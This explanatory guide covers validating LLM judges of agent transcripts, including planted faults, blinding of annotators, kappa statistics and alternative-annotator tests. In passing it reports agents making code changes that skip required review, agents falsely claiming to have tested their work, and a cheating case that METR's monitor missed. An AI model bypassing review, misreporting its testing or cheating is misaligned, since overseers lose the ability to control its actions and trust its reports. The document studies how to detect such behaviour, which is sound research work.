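A judge may not need the whole source to check a claim. In one experiment, a judge that received only the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the text, found 98% as many errors as it did with the full source, though with slightly more false alarms. This shortcut wouldn't work for detecting that an agent ran no test after its last change, because the judge has to read every later command to know that none of them was a test.

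### When the label and the question differ

A planted fault gives a true label for one specific question. If the judge answers a broader question, a correct answer can be scored as an error.

In *Eval-Pair Matrix*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) planted false facts in source passages, such as changing a 48% rise in attendance at a basketball league to 35%. Three models answered questions using the altered passages, then judged every answer against the originals without knowing what had changed. The label recorded only whether an answer repeated the planted falsehood, but the judges had to flag any factual error.

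One question was about how recent changes by the SEC, the US securities regulator, had affected lease reporting. The answer avoided the planted falsehood but credited the SEC with the effects of a rule that the source attributes to FASB, a different body. A judge flagged this mistake, but the flag counted as a false alarm under the label.

A human reviewer examined 25 of these apparent false alarms. In 22 the judge had found another real error, in two the label was wrong, and one was unclear. None was clearly a false alarm, but with only 25 cases, the true share could still be as high as about 12%. The result also depends on a single reviewer's decisions.

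The same thing could happen with the price-parsing run. Suppose a researcher deletes the agent's test and asks the judge whether the agent made any mistakes. The judge might notice that the code removes only one comma and flag both the original and the edited transcript. Both answers would be correct, but the pair would add nothing to the judge's paired discrimination. Asking the `tested_fix` question instead avoids this, because deleting the test changes its answer.

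### Planting faults for the testing question

A researcher can use the rubric's rules to decide which faults to plant. Each change below starts from a run in which the agent made a fix, tested it once and stopped.

| Change to the transcript | Correct answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| Delete the test and its output | No |
| Replace the test with a command that displays the edited file | No |
| Add a message after the test in which the agent renames a variable in the fix | No |
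| Add a message after the test in which the agent rewords a comment | Yes |

The last change is a control that shows whether the judge reacts to the missing test or to any late edit. Ghafouri included 60 such controls, including runs with reordered fields or an extra zero at the end of a decimal, and they barely changed the results. The researcher should also renumber the messages and remove later references to a deleted test, or the judge may react to the gap instead of the missing behaviour.

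She should plant faults in both passed and failed runs, then report and compare both of the judge's error rates for each group. Paired discrimination alone could hide a problem that these error rates would reveal. The hypothetical informed judge described earlier would have a paired discrimination of 0.70 on passed runs and 0.65 on failed ones, a seemingly small difference, but it created a false gap of 17 points.

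### Planted faults and real ones

Mohammadi also let a language model run the support desk for 60 cases. A rule-based program found faults in 13 of them, and in all 13 the agent had stopped too early. The step-checking judge flagged only six of the 13, although it had caught 44 of 50 planted early stops in the same round of tests. Every planted early stop ended with the same message that the agent was looking into the request. In the seven real cases the judge missed, the agent's reply read as if the matter were settled.

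The reply-only judge flagged 11 of the 13 faulty runs and 18 of the 47 others, a difference of 46 percentage points. The step-checking judge flagged 6 of the 13 and 4 of the 47, a difference of 38 points, so it no longer had the large advantage it had shown on planted faults. Thirteen faulty runs are too few to show which judge is better. Some of the 47 others may also have been faulty, because the program couldn't detect wrong lookups or invented promises. The same model acted as both agent and judge.

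Planted faults can be easier to spot than real ones because they don't quite fit the rest of the run. In 75 of Mohammadi's altered runs, the agent refunded one amount but stated another in its reply. In all 20 of its refund replies, the real agent stated the amount it had refunded. Planted faults also usually come one at a time, while a real mistake can lead to several more. KC acknowledges that simple edits don't cover subtler problems.

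The mix of runs also differs. Three-quarters of the runs in Mohammadi's main set were faulty, so the share of flags that were correct is a poor guide to the share in ordinary use. Ghafouri calculates that only 25% of the warnings from the study's strongest judge would be right if 1% of runs contained a fault, and 63% if 5% did.

A judge isn't ready to label real transcripts if it can't distinguish transcripts with planted faults from the originals. Even a judge that passes this test may miss many of the faults that agents actually produce, and measuring how many requires human labels on unaltered transcripts.

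## Collecting human labels and measuring agreement

After freezing the rubric and the judge's prompt, the researcher can draw the validation sample from transcripts she didn't use to write either one.

### Drawing the sample

A random sample is enough for a common behaviour. If the behaviour is rare, such as breaking an explicit instruction, annotators working through a random sample will spend most of their time on transcripts where it never happens. Dubois and colleagues suggest first running a broader scanner to find likely cases. The researcher can add some of these to the random sample, as long as she records how much this raised their chance of selection.

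Suppose a researcher has 2,000 transcripts, and a keyword search marks 200 of them as likely cases. She draws 100 transcripts at random, which include 10 of the marked ones, then adds 90 of the other 190 marked transcripts. Her sample contains half of the marked transcripts and one in 20 of the unmarked ones, so each marked transcript represents two in the full collection and each unmarked one represents 20.

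The annotators find 50 true cases among the 100 marked transcripts and two among the 90 unmarked ones. The judge flags 45 of the 50 and neither of the two.

```
sensitivity in the sample     = 45 / 52 = 87%
sensitivity in the collection = (45 × 2) / (50 × 2 + 2 × 20) = 64%
```

The first figure is too high because the sample contains few of the cases that the keyword search missed, and the judge missed those too. The second figure corrects for this but depends heavily on two transcripts. If the annotators had found only one unmarked case, the second figure would be 75%. The researcher would have to label more of the unmarked transcripts to get a steadier estimate.

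A program should also check that the sample includes enough passed and failed runs to compare the judge's errors between the two groups.

*How to measure human-LLM judge alignment*, a guide from Arize, which sells evaluation software, gives a margin of error for a simple percentage of about 10 percentage points with 100 independent examples and about five with 400. Sensitivity is harder to estimate because it depends only on the transcripts that contain the behaviour. If 5% of 200 transcripts contain it, there are only about ten to use. Dubois and colleagues labelled a quarter of their dataset, but the number of transcripts that contain the behaviour matters more than the share of the dataset labelled. Ten runs of one task also provide less information than single runs of ten tasks, because agents may repeat the same mistake.

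### Why the annotators must be blind too

The annotators work from the same rubric and masked transcripts as the judge. The researcher should hide the outcomes from them, along with the model names, the judge's labels and which transcripts the keyword search marked. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), a study of teams of LLM agents, hid the model's identity, the run's score and the judge's label from its human annotators.

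Suppose 50 of 100 runs failed, and both the annotators and the judge know which ones. They all label every failed run "careless" and every passed run "careful". The judge agrees with the annotators on all 100 runs, so its sensitivity and specificity are both 100%. But the label is only a copy of the outcome, and a researcher who trusted it would report that carelessness predicts failure perfectly.

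If the judge is blind to outcomes but the annotators are not, validation can favour a less accurate judge. Suppose agents were careless in 40 of 100 passed runs and 40 of 100 failed runs. Annotators who know the outcomes excuse 20 of the careless agents that passed and blame 20 careful agents that failed, so they label 20 passed runs and 60 failed runs "careless". A blind judge that labels every run correctly agrees with them on only 160 of the 200 runs. A judge that sees the outcomes and makes the same mistakes as the annotators agrees on all 200, even though it reports a 40-point gap in carelessness between passed and failed runs when the true rates are equal.

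Human annotators, like models, can sometimes infer the outcome even when it is masked. After they have submitted all their labels, the researcher can ask them to guess which runs passed and to explain what clues they used.

### Labelling twice

At least two people should label each transcript independently. Dubois and colleagues recommend randomising the order, because a transcript's position in the queue can affect its label. They had one researcher label their refusal sample because they considered refusals relatively objective. That saves time, but it can't show whether a second person would have applied the rubric the same way.

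One compromise is to have a second person label only part of the sample. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how models respond when users disagree with them, one expert labelled 320 responses. A second expert labelled 100 of them without seeing the first expert's labels or the judge's. Comparing the two sets of labels shows how consistently the two experts applied the rubric, but the other 220 labels still depend on one person.

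The annotators then discuss their disagreements and settle on a reference label. In one part of *When Patients Cut In* (2026), a study of medical chatbots, two annotators disagreed on five of 60 trials, mostly about how strictly to apply one threshold, and resolved all five in discussion. Researchers should keep the original labels and calculate human agreement from them, since agreement after discussion will be close to perfect by design.

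The annotators should settle their disagreements before anyone compares their labels with the judge's. Otherwise they may re-examine only the transcripts on which the judge disagrees with them. Suppose the judge disagrees with them on 10 of 100 transcripts, and after a second look they side with the judge on five. Agreement rises from 90% to 95%, but nobody has checked the labels on the other 90 for mistakes.

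Disagreements between the judge and the annotators are still worth examining afterwards. Selvam and Ghosh's reviewer found that most of the judges' apparent false alarms were real errors. But the main figures should come from the labels the annotators settled beforehand, and any later review should include some transcripts on which the judge and annotators agreed.

### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement is the share of transcripts that two labellers label the same way. In an example from Arize, one labeller finds five failures among 100 items and another labels everything "pass", yet their raw agreement is 95%.

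Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement with the agreement to expect if the two labellers answered independently, each giving "yes" as often as they actually did:

```
kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement)
        / (1 − expected agreement)
```

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. In Arize's example, the observed and expected agreement are both 95%, so kappa is 0.

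The next table shows two judges that each agree with the human labels on 90 of 100 transcripts. One labels a rare behaviour and the other a common one.

| | Rare behaviour | Common behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 6 | 45 |
| Only the human label is yes | 4 | 5 |
| Only the judge says yes | 6 | 5 |
| Both say no | 84 | 45 |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| Sensitivity | 0.60 | 0.90 |
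| Specificity | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Precision (share of flags that are correct) | 0.50 | 0.90 |

For the rare behaviour, the human label is "yes" for 10 transcripts and the judge's label is "yes" for 12:

```
expected agreement = 0.10 × 0.12 + 0.90 × 0.88 = 0.804
kappa              = (0.90 − 0.804) / (1 − 0.804) = 0.49
```

Most of this judge's agreement with the human labels comes from transcripts in which the behavior did not occur. It misses four of the ten true cases, and half of its flags are wrong.

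Kappa can show that a judge has a problem, but not whether it misses cases or raises false alarms. If the judge had missed six cases and raised four false alarms, instead of missing four and raising six, kappa would still be 0.49, but sensitivity would fall to 0.50 and precision would rise to 0.60. Researchers should therefore publish the counts of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives.

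They should also report confidence intervals. The 95% interval for this kappa runs from about 0.2 to 0.8, and the one for sensitivity, which depends on only ten cases, runs from about 0.31 to 0.83. The interval can be wide even when agreement is nearly perfect. In another part of *When Patients Cut In*, the judge matched the human labels on 59 of 60 trials, which gave a kappa of 0.942 with an interval from 0.795 to 1.

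### Three or more annotators

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two annotators. Observed agreement is the share of annotator pairs that agree on a transcript, averaged over all transcripts, and expected agreement comes from how often the whole group gives each answer.

Suppose three annotators label 100 transcripts. They all say "yes" to 10 and "no" to 80. They split two to one on the other 10, with the majority saying "yes" on five and "no" on five. On each split transcript, only one of the three pairs of annotators agrees.

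```
observed agreement = (90 + 10 × 1/3) / 100 = 0.933
share of "yes"     = (30 + 10 + 5) / 300 = 0.15
expected agreement = 0.15² + 0.85² = 0.745
Fleiss' kappa      = (0.933 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) = 0.74
```

Krippendorff's alpha works with disagreement instead:

```
alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement
```

It is also 0.74 here. Its advantage is that it handles missing labels and different numbers of annotators per transcript. The following table is adapted from Arize's guide.

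| Labels | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Two annotators, answers in no particular order | Cohen's kappa |
| Two annotators, ordered answers such as a scale from 1 to 5 | Weighted Cohen's kappa, which penalises near misses less |
| Three or more annotators, same number of labels per transcript | Fleiss' kappa |
| Missing labels or varying numbers of annotators | Krippendorff's alpha |

The judge shouldn't count as an annotator in the agreement calculation, because a single coefficient for the whole group wouldn't show whether the disagreement came from the judge or from the human annotators.

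### Where the kappa bands come from

Many papers describe kappa in words, using bands that Landis and Koch published in 1977. *BLUEX v2* (2026), a benchmark built from Brazilian university entrance exams, gives the top two bands as "substantial" agreement for 0.61 to 0.80 and "almost perfect" for 0.81 to 1.00. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) uses the same scale to call its judge's kappa of 0.71 substantial.

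The bands are conventions, including the 0.61 cutoff for "substantial" agreement. Kappa also depends on how common the behaviour is, so a judge can move between bands while its error rates stay the same. For example, a judge that catches 90% of true cases and correctly leaves 90% of the others unflagged has a kappa of 0.80 if half of the transcripts contain the behaviour, 0.59 if 10% do, and 0.14 if 1% do.

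Whether the judge is good enough depends on what the researcher wants to do with it. If she wants to send flagged transcripts to a person for review, the low kappa for the rarest behaviour reflects a real problem, because about 92% of the flags for that behaviour would be wrong. If she wants to compare how often a behaviour occurs in passed and failed runs, the measured gap would be 0.80 times the true gap in all three cases, provided the judge's error rates are the same for both groups.

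Some researchers use PABAK, a version of kappa adjusted for how common the behaviour is. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) reports it alongside ordinary kappa and raw agreement. For a yes-or-no label, PABAK is twice the raw agreement minus 1, so both judges in the earlier table would score 0.80. PABAK is steadier than kappa, but it does not show that one of the judges misses 40% of the cases.

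### When people disagree

Annotators may disagree because one of them overlooked a message, which discussion should resolve. In other cases, they see the same evidence but read the rule differently. For example, an agent might test its fix by running a script that prints an error if it crashes and nothing otherwise. The `tested_fix` rubric requires a command that "prints something that could have shown the fix to be wrong". One annotator may count the error message that would have appeared, while another answers "no" because the script printed nothing.

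If annotators still disagree about a case after discussing it, the reference label should stay "ambiguous". Forcing a "yes" or "no" would make the judge's measured accuracy depend on which annotator won the argument.

Three annotators choosing between two answers always produce a majority, but a two-to-one vote is weaker evidence than a unanimous one. The `tested_fix` rubric allows four answers, so there may be no majority, because each annotator can choose a different one. Arize recommends keeping the vote counts and reporting the judge's results separately for clear and disputed cases. A judge that often contradicts unanimous annotators has a more serious problem than one that errs only on the disputed cases.

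How researchers count ambiguous cases can change kappa a lot. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) counts them as agreeing with the judge and reports kappas between 0.84 and 0.92 in one set of comparisons. For the rare behaviour in the earlier table, suppose five of the ten disagreements were really ambiguous (two that the judge didn't flag and three that it did). Counting them as errors gives the original kappa of 0.49, leaving them out gives 0.68, and counting them as agreement gives 0.75. A researcher can report all three, and should check whether failed runs are ambiguous more often than passed ones.

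Human disagreement also helps researchers interpret the judge's score, but it doesn't set an upper limit on that score, although *BLUEX v2* describes human agreement as the "practical ceiling". Suppose three annotators each label 80% of transcripts correctly and make their mistakes independently. Any two of them would agree on only 68% of transcripts, but a perfect judge would agree with each annotator on 80% and with the majority on about 90%.

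Comparing a judge with a majority vote makes the judge look better than it is. On one question, *The Collaboration Tax* reports a kappa of 0.707 between the judge and the majority of four experts, while agreement among the experts was 0.398. It attributes the difference to voting, which averages out individual inconsistencies. To see whether the judge does as well as a person, researchers should compare its agreement with each annotator to the annotators' agreement with one another.

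For a judge to match human agreement isn't enough if that agreement is poor. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, kappa on one question was 0.52 between the judge and the human labels and 0.54 between the two experts. The study reasonably concludes that much of the difficulty lies in the question. The judge may be nearly as good as a second expert, but the labels are still unreliable.

### Testing whether a judge can replace an annotator

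None of these coefficients has a natural passing threshold. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) instead test whether the judge represents a group of annotators about as well as a member of that group does.

The test leaves out one annotator at a time. Suppose Anna is one of three annotators who labelled 100 transcripts. For each transcript, the researcher checks whether Anna's label or the judge's matches more of the other two annotators' labels. The judge's score is the share of transcripts on which it beats or ties with Anna, and Anna's score is calculated the same way.

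```
Anna closer to the others:      12 transcripts
judge closer to the others:      8
ties:                           80

judge's score = (8 + 80) / 100  = 0.88
Anna's score  = (12 + 80) / 100 = 0.92
```

The judge wins against Anna if its score is significantly higher than hers minus a margin. This margin reflects how much cheaper the judge is than a person. Calderon and colleagues suggest a margin of 0.20 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.10 for crowd workers. They use a paired t-test and correct for running one test per annotator. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators, which means two out of three here.

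In the example, the judge beats Anna with the margin for experts but not with the margin for crowd workers. Passing therefore doesn't mean that the judge is as accurate as a person. The margin is largest for experts, which makes sense when deciding whether to pay for more expert labels, but less sense when a few percentage points of error could create or hide a finding. Calderon and colleagues accept any margin that the researcher can justify, and they count the consequences of labelling mistakes as one consideration.

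The test assumes that the transcripts are a random sample and that at least three people have labelled them. It needs at least 30 transcripts, and Calderon and colleagues recommend 50 to 100. A researcher who added extra likely cases should run it only on the randomly drawn part of the sample. The test uses the annotators' collective judgment as the reference because there is no independent record of the right answers. A judge can pass by outdoing careless annotators, so Calderon and colleagues insist on reporting how well the annotators agree.

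The test can also pass a judge that never detects a rare behaviour. Suppose three experts agree on all 100 transcripts and find the behaviour in 10. A judge that always answers "no" ties with the left-out expert on 90 transcripts and loses on 10, so the judge scores 0.90 and the expert scores 1.00. With a margin of 0.20, the judge counts as beating all three experts and passes.

Calderon and colleagues acknowledge this flaw and propose giving more weight to transcripts with the rarer label, so that each label has the same total weight. This correction is essential when the behaviour is rare. With it, the same judge scores 0.50 against the expert's 1.00 and fails.

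The newer test in *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) is less vulnerable to this. The test repeatedly draws three human labels for each transcript, replaces one with the judge's label, and recalculates Krippendorff's alpha. The judge passes if the replacement lowers alpha by no more than a small margin, by default 10% of the human disagreement. In the example above, replacing one of the three unanimous labels with "no" would lower alpha from 1 to about 0.47, so the judge that always answers "no" would fail.

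This test doesn't require the same people to label every transcript, so it suits projects in which each annotator has time for only a few. Omar and colleagues found that about 100 items are often enough, and recommend using the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2. They also checked the test on images with known correct labels. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average annotator passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

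Both tests measure whether a judge can replace an annotator across the whole sample. A judge could pass either test and still miss more cases in failed runs than in passed ones.

### Reliability and validity

A judge's labels are reliable if they stay the same across repeat runs or across different judges, and valid if they match the behaviour in the transcript. Repeat runs can reveal some errors. If two runs disagree on 12 of 300 yes-or-no labels, one label in each pair must be wrong, so at least 12 of the 600 labels are wrong. This count leaves out mistakes the judge makes in both runs. Different judges may also make the same mistake if their developers trained them on similar data.

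Agreement with human labels is better evidence of validity, because people are less likely to make the same mistakes as a model. Annotators and the judge can still share some mistakes, even when both are blind to the outcome. For example, an agent may write confidently throughout a long transcript that it has tested everything when it hasn't. If the annotators and the judge both believe it without checking the commands, they will agree on the wrong answer. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't detect errors that a model shares with the annotators.

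To find errors that annotators and the judge share, researchers need evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's reading of the transcript. They can add transcripts with planted faults to the annotators' queue and see whether people miss the same faults as the judge. For the testing question, they can also replay the agent's commands with a coverage tool, which records which lines of code ran. If the agent's test never ran the changed line, the correct label is "no", even if all the annotators and the judge said "yes".

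## What comparisons with human labels have found

Reported agreement between LLM judges and human annotators ranges from near-perfect to only slightly better than chance. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) reports a kappa of 0.97 for a judge that labels how one coding agent responds when another needs help. *MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a kappa of 0.142 for a judge that decides whether a simulated user behaved plausibly. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) has the largest of these comparisons, covering 30 combinations of judging method and language model that judged whether a phone agent had completed its task.

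| Study and label | Transcripts | Annotators | What the annotators didn't see | Agreement with the judge | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choudhury and colleagues: how the agent responded | 50 | Two of the authors | Judge's labels, when settling disagreements; blinding to outcomes not reported | 98%, kappa 0.97 | Not reported |
| Same study: how the help came about | About 25 of the 50 | Same | Same | 92%, kappa 0.83 | Not reported |
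| Same study: whether the other agent asked directly | About 25 of the 50 | Same | Same | 96%, kappa 0.92 | Not reported |
| Ma and colleagues: whether the agent succeeded | 100 | Three experts, majority vote | Judge's verdicts | 86%, kappa 0.709 | Missed successes |
| Same study: whether the simulated user behaved plausibly | 100 | One | Judge's verdicts | 77%, kappa 0.142 | Missed six of ten failures and raised 17 false alarms |
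| Wang and colleagues: whether the agent succeeded | 931 | Two to four of nine graduate students per transcript | Not stated in the main text | 76% to 91% | Depends on the judge's model |

Only the judge in the first three rows is outcome-blind. In the two rows on agent success, the judge labels the outcome itself, so there is no separate result to hide from it.

### One agent doing another a favour

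In Choudhury and colleagues' main experiment, two agents called Alice and Bob work on separate tasks in the same code repository, and each can edit only its own files. If Alice's task requires a change to one of Bob's files, the rules require the request to go to a reviewer. After two warm-up tasks, the reviewer stops responding. Bob can still make the change for Alice without review, which the researchers call a favour.

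The judge, GPT-6-Sol, receives the evidence from one task at a time: the messages that reached Bob, his public replies and his successful edits, but not the results of the hidden tests that score the task. It classifies whether Bob made the change, approved it in words only, refused or did nothing. If Bob made the change, it also classifies whether Alice had asked him directly or he had picked up a request meant for the reviewer. For tasks without a favour, a second call checks only whether Alice made a direct request. The judge must quote the text that supports its answers, and the researchers correct unresolved labels by hand.

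To validate the judge, they randomly chose 50 of their 400 main runs and took one task from each, so that no run contributed two similar cases. Two authors labelled the tasks independently, then settled their disagreements without seeing the judge's labels. The judge agreed with them on 49 of the 50 responses. The other two accuracy figures correspond to about two mistakes among 25 favours and one among 25 tasks without a favour. These results are good, but the samples are small. With two mistakes in 25, the 95% confidence interval for accuracy runs from about 75% to 98%.

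Choudhury and colleagues don't report how often the two annotators agreed before their discussion, or whether they knew which tasks had passed. The annotators worked from the raw transcripts of both agents, and the agents receive their test results after each task, so the annotators may have seen results that the judge didn't. Knowing the results probably had little effect on their judgments of whether Bob had edited a file, because they could check the transcript for the edit.

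Raw transcripts also let annotators check the extraction step, in which a program selected the messages and edits for the judge. Annotators who read everything can catch important omissions that they would miss if they read only the judge's extract, as long as someone first removes the test results.

The hidden tests provide a further check on the judge's label for whether Bob made the change, because the experiment is designed so that Alice can almost never pass without it. Across all 4,000 tasks in the main experiment, the agent that needed help passed without a favour only 12 times, using workarounds that the tests failed to catch, and failed despite a favour another 12 times. The judge's labels are therefore consistent with the test results in 99.4% of tasks. The judge didn't know the results and so couldn't have copied them, which makes this agreement evidence that it can tell when Bob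 made the change.

The same figures can't show that favours lead to success in general, because the researchers built the tasks so that success depended on favours. They also don't measure whether the judge can tell a direct request from an indirect one. How reliable that label needs to be depends on the size of the difference a researcher wants to report. In one version of the experiment, Bob acted on a direct request in 10.6% of the favours when both agents were DeepSeek models and 77.9% when both were Claude models. Occasional labelling mistakes are very unlikely to explain that gap, but they could easily explain why the Claude figure changed from 77.9% to 74.0% when the researchers used different warm-up tasks.

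### Four judges and the same 100 runs

In Ma and colleagues' benchmark, agents help a simulated user with tasks that involve photographs, charts or screenshots, such as extracting prices from product images and filling a shopping cart. A judge based on Claude 4.5 Sonnet reads the conversation, the tool calls and their results. It passes a run only if the agent completed the task, followed the details of the request, used its tools properly, caused no unwanted side effects and reported accurate information. The judge is instructed to trust the tools' outputs but not the agent's claims.

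Three experts independently labelled 100 runs, 20 from each of five agent configurations. They used the same instructions and record of changes to the app's database as the judge, so disagreements between the experts and the judge couldn't be due to different evidence. Pairs of experts agreed on 89% of the runs, and their majority vote passed 44 runs. The researchers compared four judges with that vote.

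| Judge | Accuracy | Cohen's kappa | Successes it failed | Failures it passed | Runs it passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 86% | 0.709 | 27% | 4% | 34 |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 87% | 0.741 | 7% | 18% | 51 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 84% | 0.677 | 16% | 16% | 46 |
| GPT-5.4 | 80% | 0.578 | 41% | 4% | 28 |

Claude and Qwen are almost equally accurate, but Claude passes 34 runs and Qwen passes 51, so using one or the other would lead to very different estimates of how good the agents are. Gemini is slightly less accurate than either, but its total of 46 is closest to the human total because it wrongly passes about as many runs as it wrongly fails.

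Ma and colleagues chose Claude as their main judge because it rarely passes a failed run, and they argue that readers should treat the success rates it reports as a lower bound. That is reasonable for strong agents but less so for weak ones, which have more failed runs that the judge could pass by mistake. If the judge's error rates were the same for every agent, wrongly passed and wrongly failed runs would balance at a true success rate of about 12%, and below that the judge would overstate success. The weakest agent in the benchmark scored 11.6%. The exact crossover point is very uncertain, however, because the 4% rate of wrongly passed runs is based on only two mistakes among 56 failed runs.

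Agreement with human experts was another reason for choosing Claude over the other two proprietary models. Choosing a judge by its agreement figures tends to inflate those figures, though probably only slightly with three candidates. Measuring agreement again on new human labels would remove this bias.

### Strict judges and lenient judges

Wang and colleagues collected 931 runs in which four agents used Android apps. Two to four graduate students watched each run and labelled it a success or a failure, then discussed any disagreement. Pairs of students initially agreed 88.4% of the time. The researchers tested five published judging methods and a simple one of their own, each with five language models. Their own method receives the task, the list of actions and up to 48 screenshots from throughout the run.

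The simple method did best with three of the five models, reaching 90.9% accuracy with Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5-mini had the lowest accuracy, 76.4%, when it saw only the last screenshot and a description of its layout, but it reached 90.8% with the simple method. A judge can therefore do much better if it sees more than the end of the run, even when the question is about the result. An agent may complete its task halfway through and then open another screen, so the last screenshot doesn't show that the task was completed.

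Wang and colleagues also looked for runs that at least four of the five published methods misjudged. With GPT-5-mini as the judge model, there were 48 such runs, and 30 of them were successes that the judges marked as failures. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B, there were 78, and 71 of them were failures that the judges marked as successes. The Qwen judges often overlooked a condition in the task, such as finding the *nearest* car park, or accepted partly finished work.

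Ma and colleagues found the same pattern with newer models. GPT-5.4 was strict and Qwen 3.5 was lenient. The two studies show that changing the judge's model can change the reported success rate a lot, but they aren't enough to show that every GPT or Qwen model behaves this way.

These errors can also change which agent appears to be better. Wang and colleagues ranked 24 combinations of agent and benchmark by success rate, and found that a combination could move by up to 13 places depending on the quality of the judge. Judges with a higher F1 score produced rankings closer to the human ranking (rank correlation 0.90 across the 30 judges). Precision, the share of the judge's passes that were correct, had no such relationship with how closely the rankings matched. A very strict judge can have high precision and still miss many successes.

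Outcome labels from programs can also be wrong. On runs from AndroidWorld, one of the six benchmarks in the study, the built-in rule-based checker agreed with the human labels 94.6% of the time. Some of the disagreements may be human mistakes. Still, a conflict between a behaviour label and an outcome label doesn't necessarily mean that the judge was wrong.

Judging success and labelling behaviour require different evidence. A judge can often tell whether an agent saved an appointment by looking at the calendar afterwards. But the final calendar may look the same whether or not the agent checked the date before saving, so the judge has to follow the order of events to label that behaviour. A judge that scores 90% on success may therefore still be poor at applying a behavioural rubric like `tested_fix`.

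### The judge that watched the simulated user

In Ma and colleagues' benchmark, a language model plays the user, and a second judge checks whether it makes the requests in its script, delivers the right images, stays consistent and sounds natural. This behaviour label should not depend on whether the agent succeeded.

One annotator labelled the same 100 runs and found the user's behaviour acceptable in 90. The table shows how the judge's verdicts compared.

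| | Judge: acceptable | Judge: unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator: acceptable | 73 | 17 |
| Annotator: unacceptable | 6 | 4 |

The judge agreed with the annotator on 77 of 100 runs, fewer than the 90 it would have matched by calling every user acceptable. It found only four of the ten bad users, and 17 of its 21 warnings were false alarms. With so few bad users in the sample, its true detection rate could be anywhere from about 17% to 69%.

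The kappa is low mainly because the judge is poor at this task, at least by the standard of this one annotator. Ma and colleagues attribute it to the rarity of bad users, which does lower kappa, but if half of the users had been bad and the judge had made errors at the same rates, kappa would have risen only from 0.14 to 0.21. Some of the false alarms may come from different standards, because the annotator accepted mildly unnatural messages, while the judge can fail a user for that alone.

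The researchers also checked whether bad users affected their main results. They removed every run in which the judge had found the user unacceptable, and the ranking of the agents stayed the same. This check offers limited reassurance because it relies on the same judge. In the validation sample, removing the 21 flagged runs would reduce the share of bad users only from 10% to 7.6%, and it would discard 17 runs with good users.

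They also report that user and agent success rates are strongly correlated (0.81), which they take as a sign that the judges and the simulated user are reliable. The correlation could reflect a real connection, since a user who leaves out an important detail makes the agent's task harder. But it would also appear if the judge attributed the agent's failures to users. This could happen because the same language model assigns both labels and reads the whole conversation, which often shows that the agent failed.

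The judge has instructions not to penalise the user for the agent's mistakes. In experiments by Fischhoff and by Brown and colleagues, similar instructions sometimes reduced the effect but didn't remove it entirely. The correlation between the two labels therefore can't show that they are reliable, because a shared error could have produced it. The 90 runs with acceptable users could help settle this. If the judge raises false alarms on them more often when the agent failed, some of the correlation comes from the judge.

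### Hiding more than the score

Some studies use tasks with no pass or fail outcome to hide from the judge. *Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives agents tasks in which two values conflict, such as obeying a supervisor and protecting someone from harm, and neither choice is the right answer. A judge reads the whole run and scores how strongly the agent's actions support each value, using a rubric written for that task. The rubric describes the actions that would earn a 0, 1 or 2 on each item.

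The researchers used psychologists for their human studies. Unless a study required otherwise, the psychologists didn't know which model they were looking at, what scores the automatic system had given or each item's intended label. They also practised on a separate batch that the researchers left out of the analysis.

Hiding the intended label matters because the researchers wrote two example runs for each task, one to express each value, and a psychologist who knew that a run was meant to express loyalty might find loyalty in it. A researcher who asks people to check planted faults creates the same problem if she tells them which transcripts she altered.

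The judge has less protection from the researchers' expectations because its rubric names both values and marks which items belong to each, revealing what a high score on each item is supposed to mean. To limit the influence of words alone, the researchers instruct the judge in the prompt to give the most weight to tool outputs and changes in the environment, then to the agent's actions, and the least to the agent's stated reasoning. They also instruct it not to count failure automatically as support for either value. This rule is useful for any behaviour judge, because an agent can fail for reasons unrelated to the behaviour.

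One weakness of the prompt is that the judge must score every item, even if the agent never faced the relevant choice. A zero can mean either that the agent acted against the value or that the choice never arose. Dong and colleagues let the judge answer "insufficient evidence" in its overall assessment of the run, but not on the individual items that produce the scores. If some models end their runs early and face fewer choices, their scores on both values may be misleadingly low. A separate answer for "the choice never arose" would prevent this.

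### Behaviours that hardly ever happen

Validation is much harder when a behaviour is rare. In Choudhury and colleagues' main experiment, the judge labelled only 57 of 4,000 responses as refusals, or 1.4%. A random sample of 50 tasks has about an even chance of containing no refusals. The kappa of 0.97 for this label is therefore good evidence that the judge can recognise a file edit but almost no evidence that it can recognise a refusal.

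This affects the study's finding that agents that don't make the change have usually failed to act, not refused. The judge put 1,292 tasks in the "no action" category. If 5% of those were actually refusals, there would be 65 more refusals, and the refusal rate would more than double. The finding would still hold, because refusals would remain much less common than inaction, but a comparison of refusal rates between models could change completely.

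A sample large enough to validate a judge on one set of agents can be too small for another. One model in UK AISI's study refused in at least 30% of its attempts, so fifty random transcripts from it would contain about 15 refusals or more. Fifty tasks from Choudhury and colleagues' agents would usually contain none or one. Validating a judge on the first model therefore gives little evidence about how it handles refusals by the other agents, especially if they word them differently.

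Adding likely cases to the sample helps, but how researchers find them also matters. Searching for unusually high scores is worthwhile, since METR found a case of cheating this way that its model-based monitor had missed. But cases found through high scores are an incomplete test of a judge, because they leave out attempts to cheat that gained the agent little or nothing.

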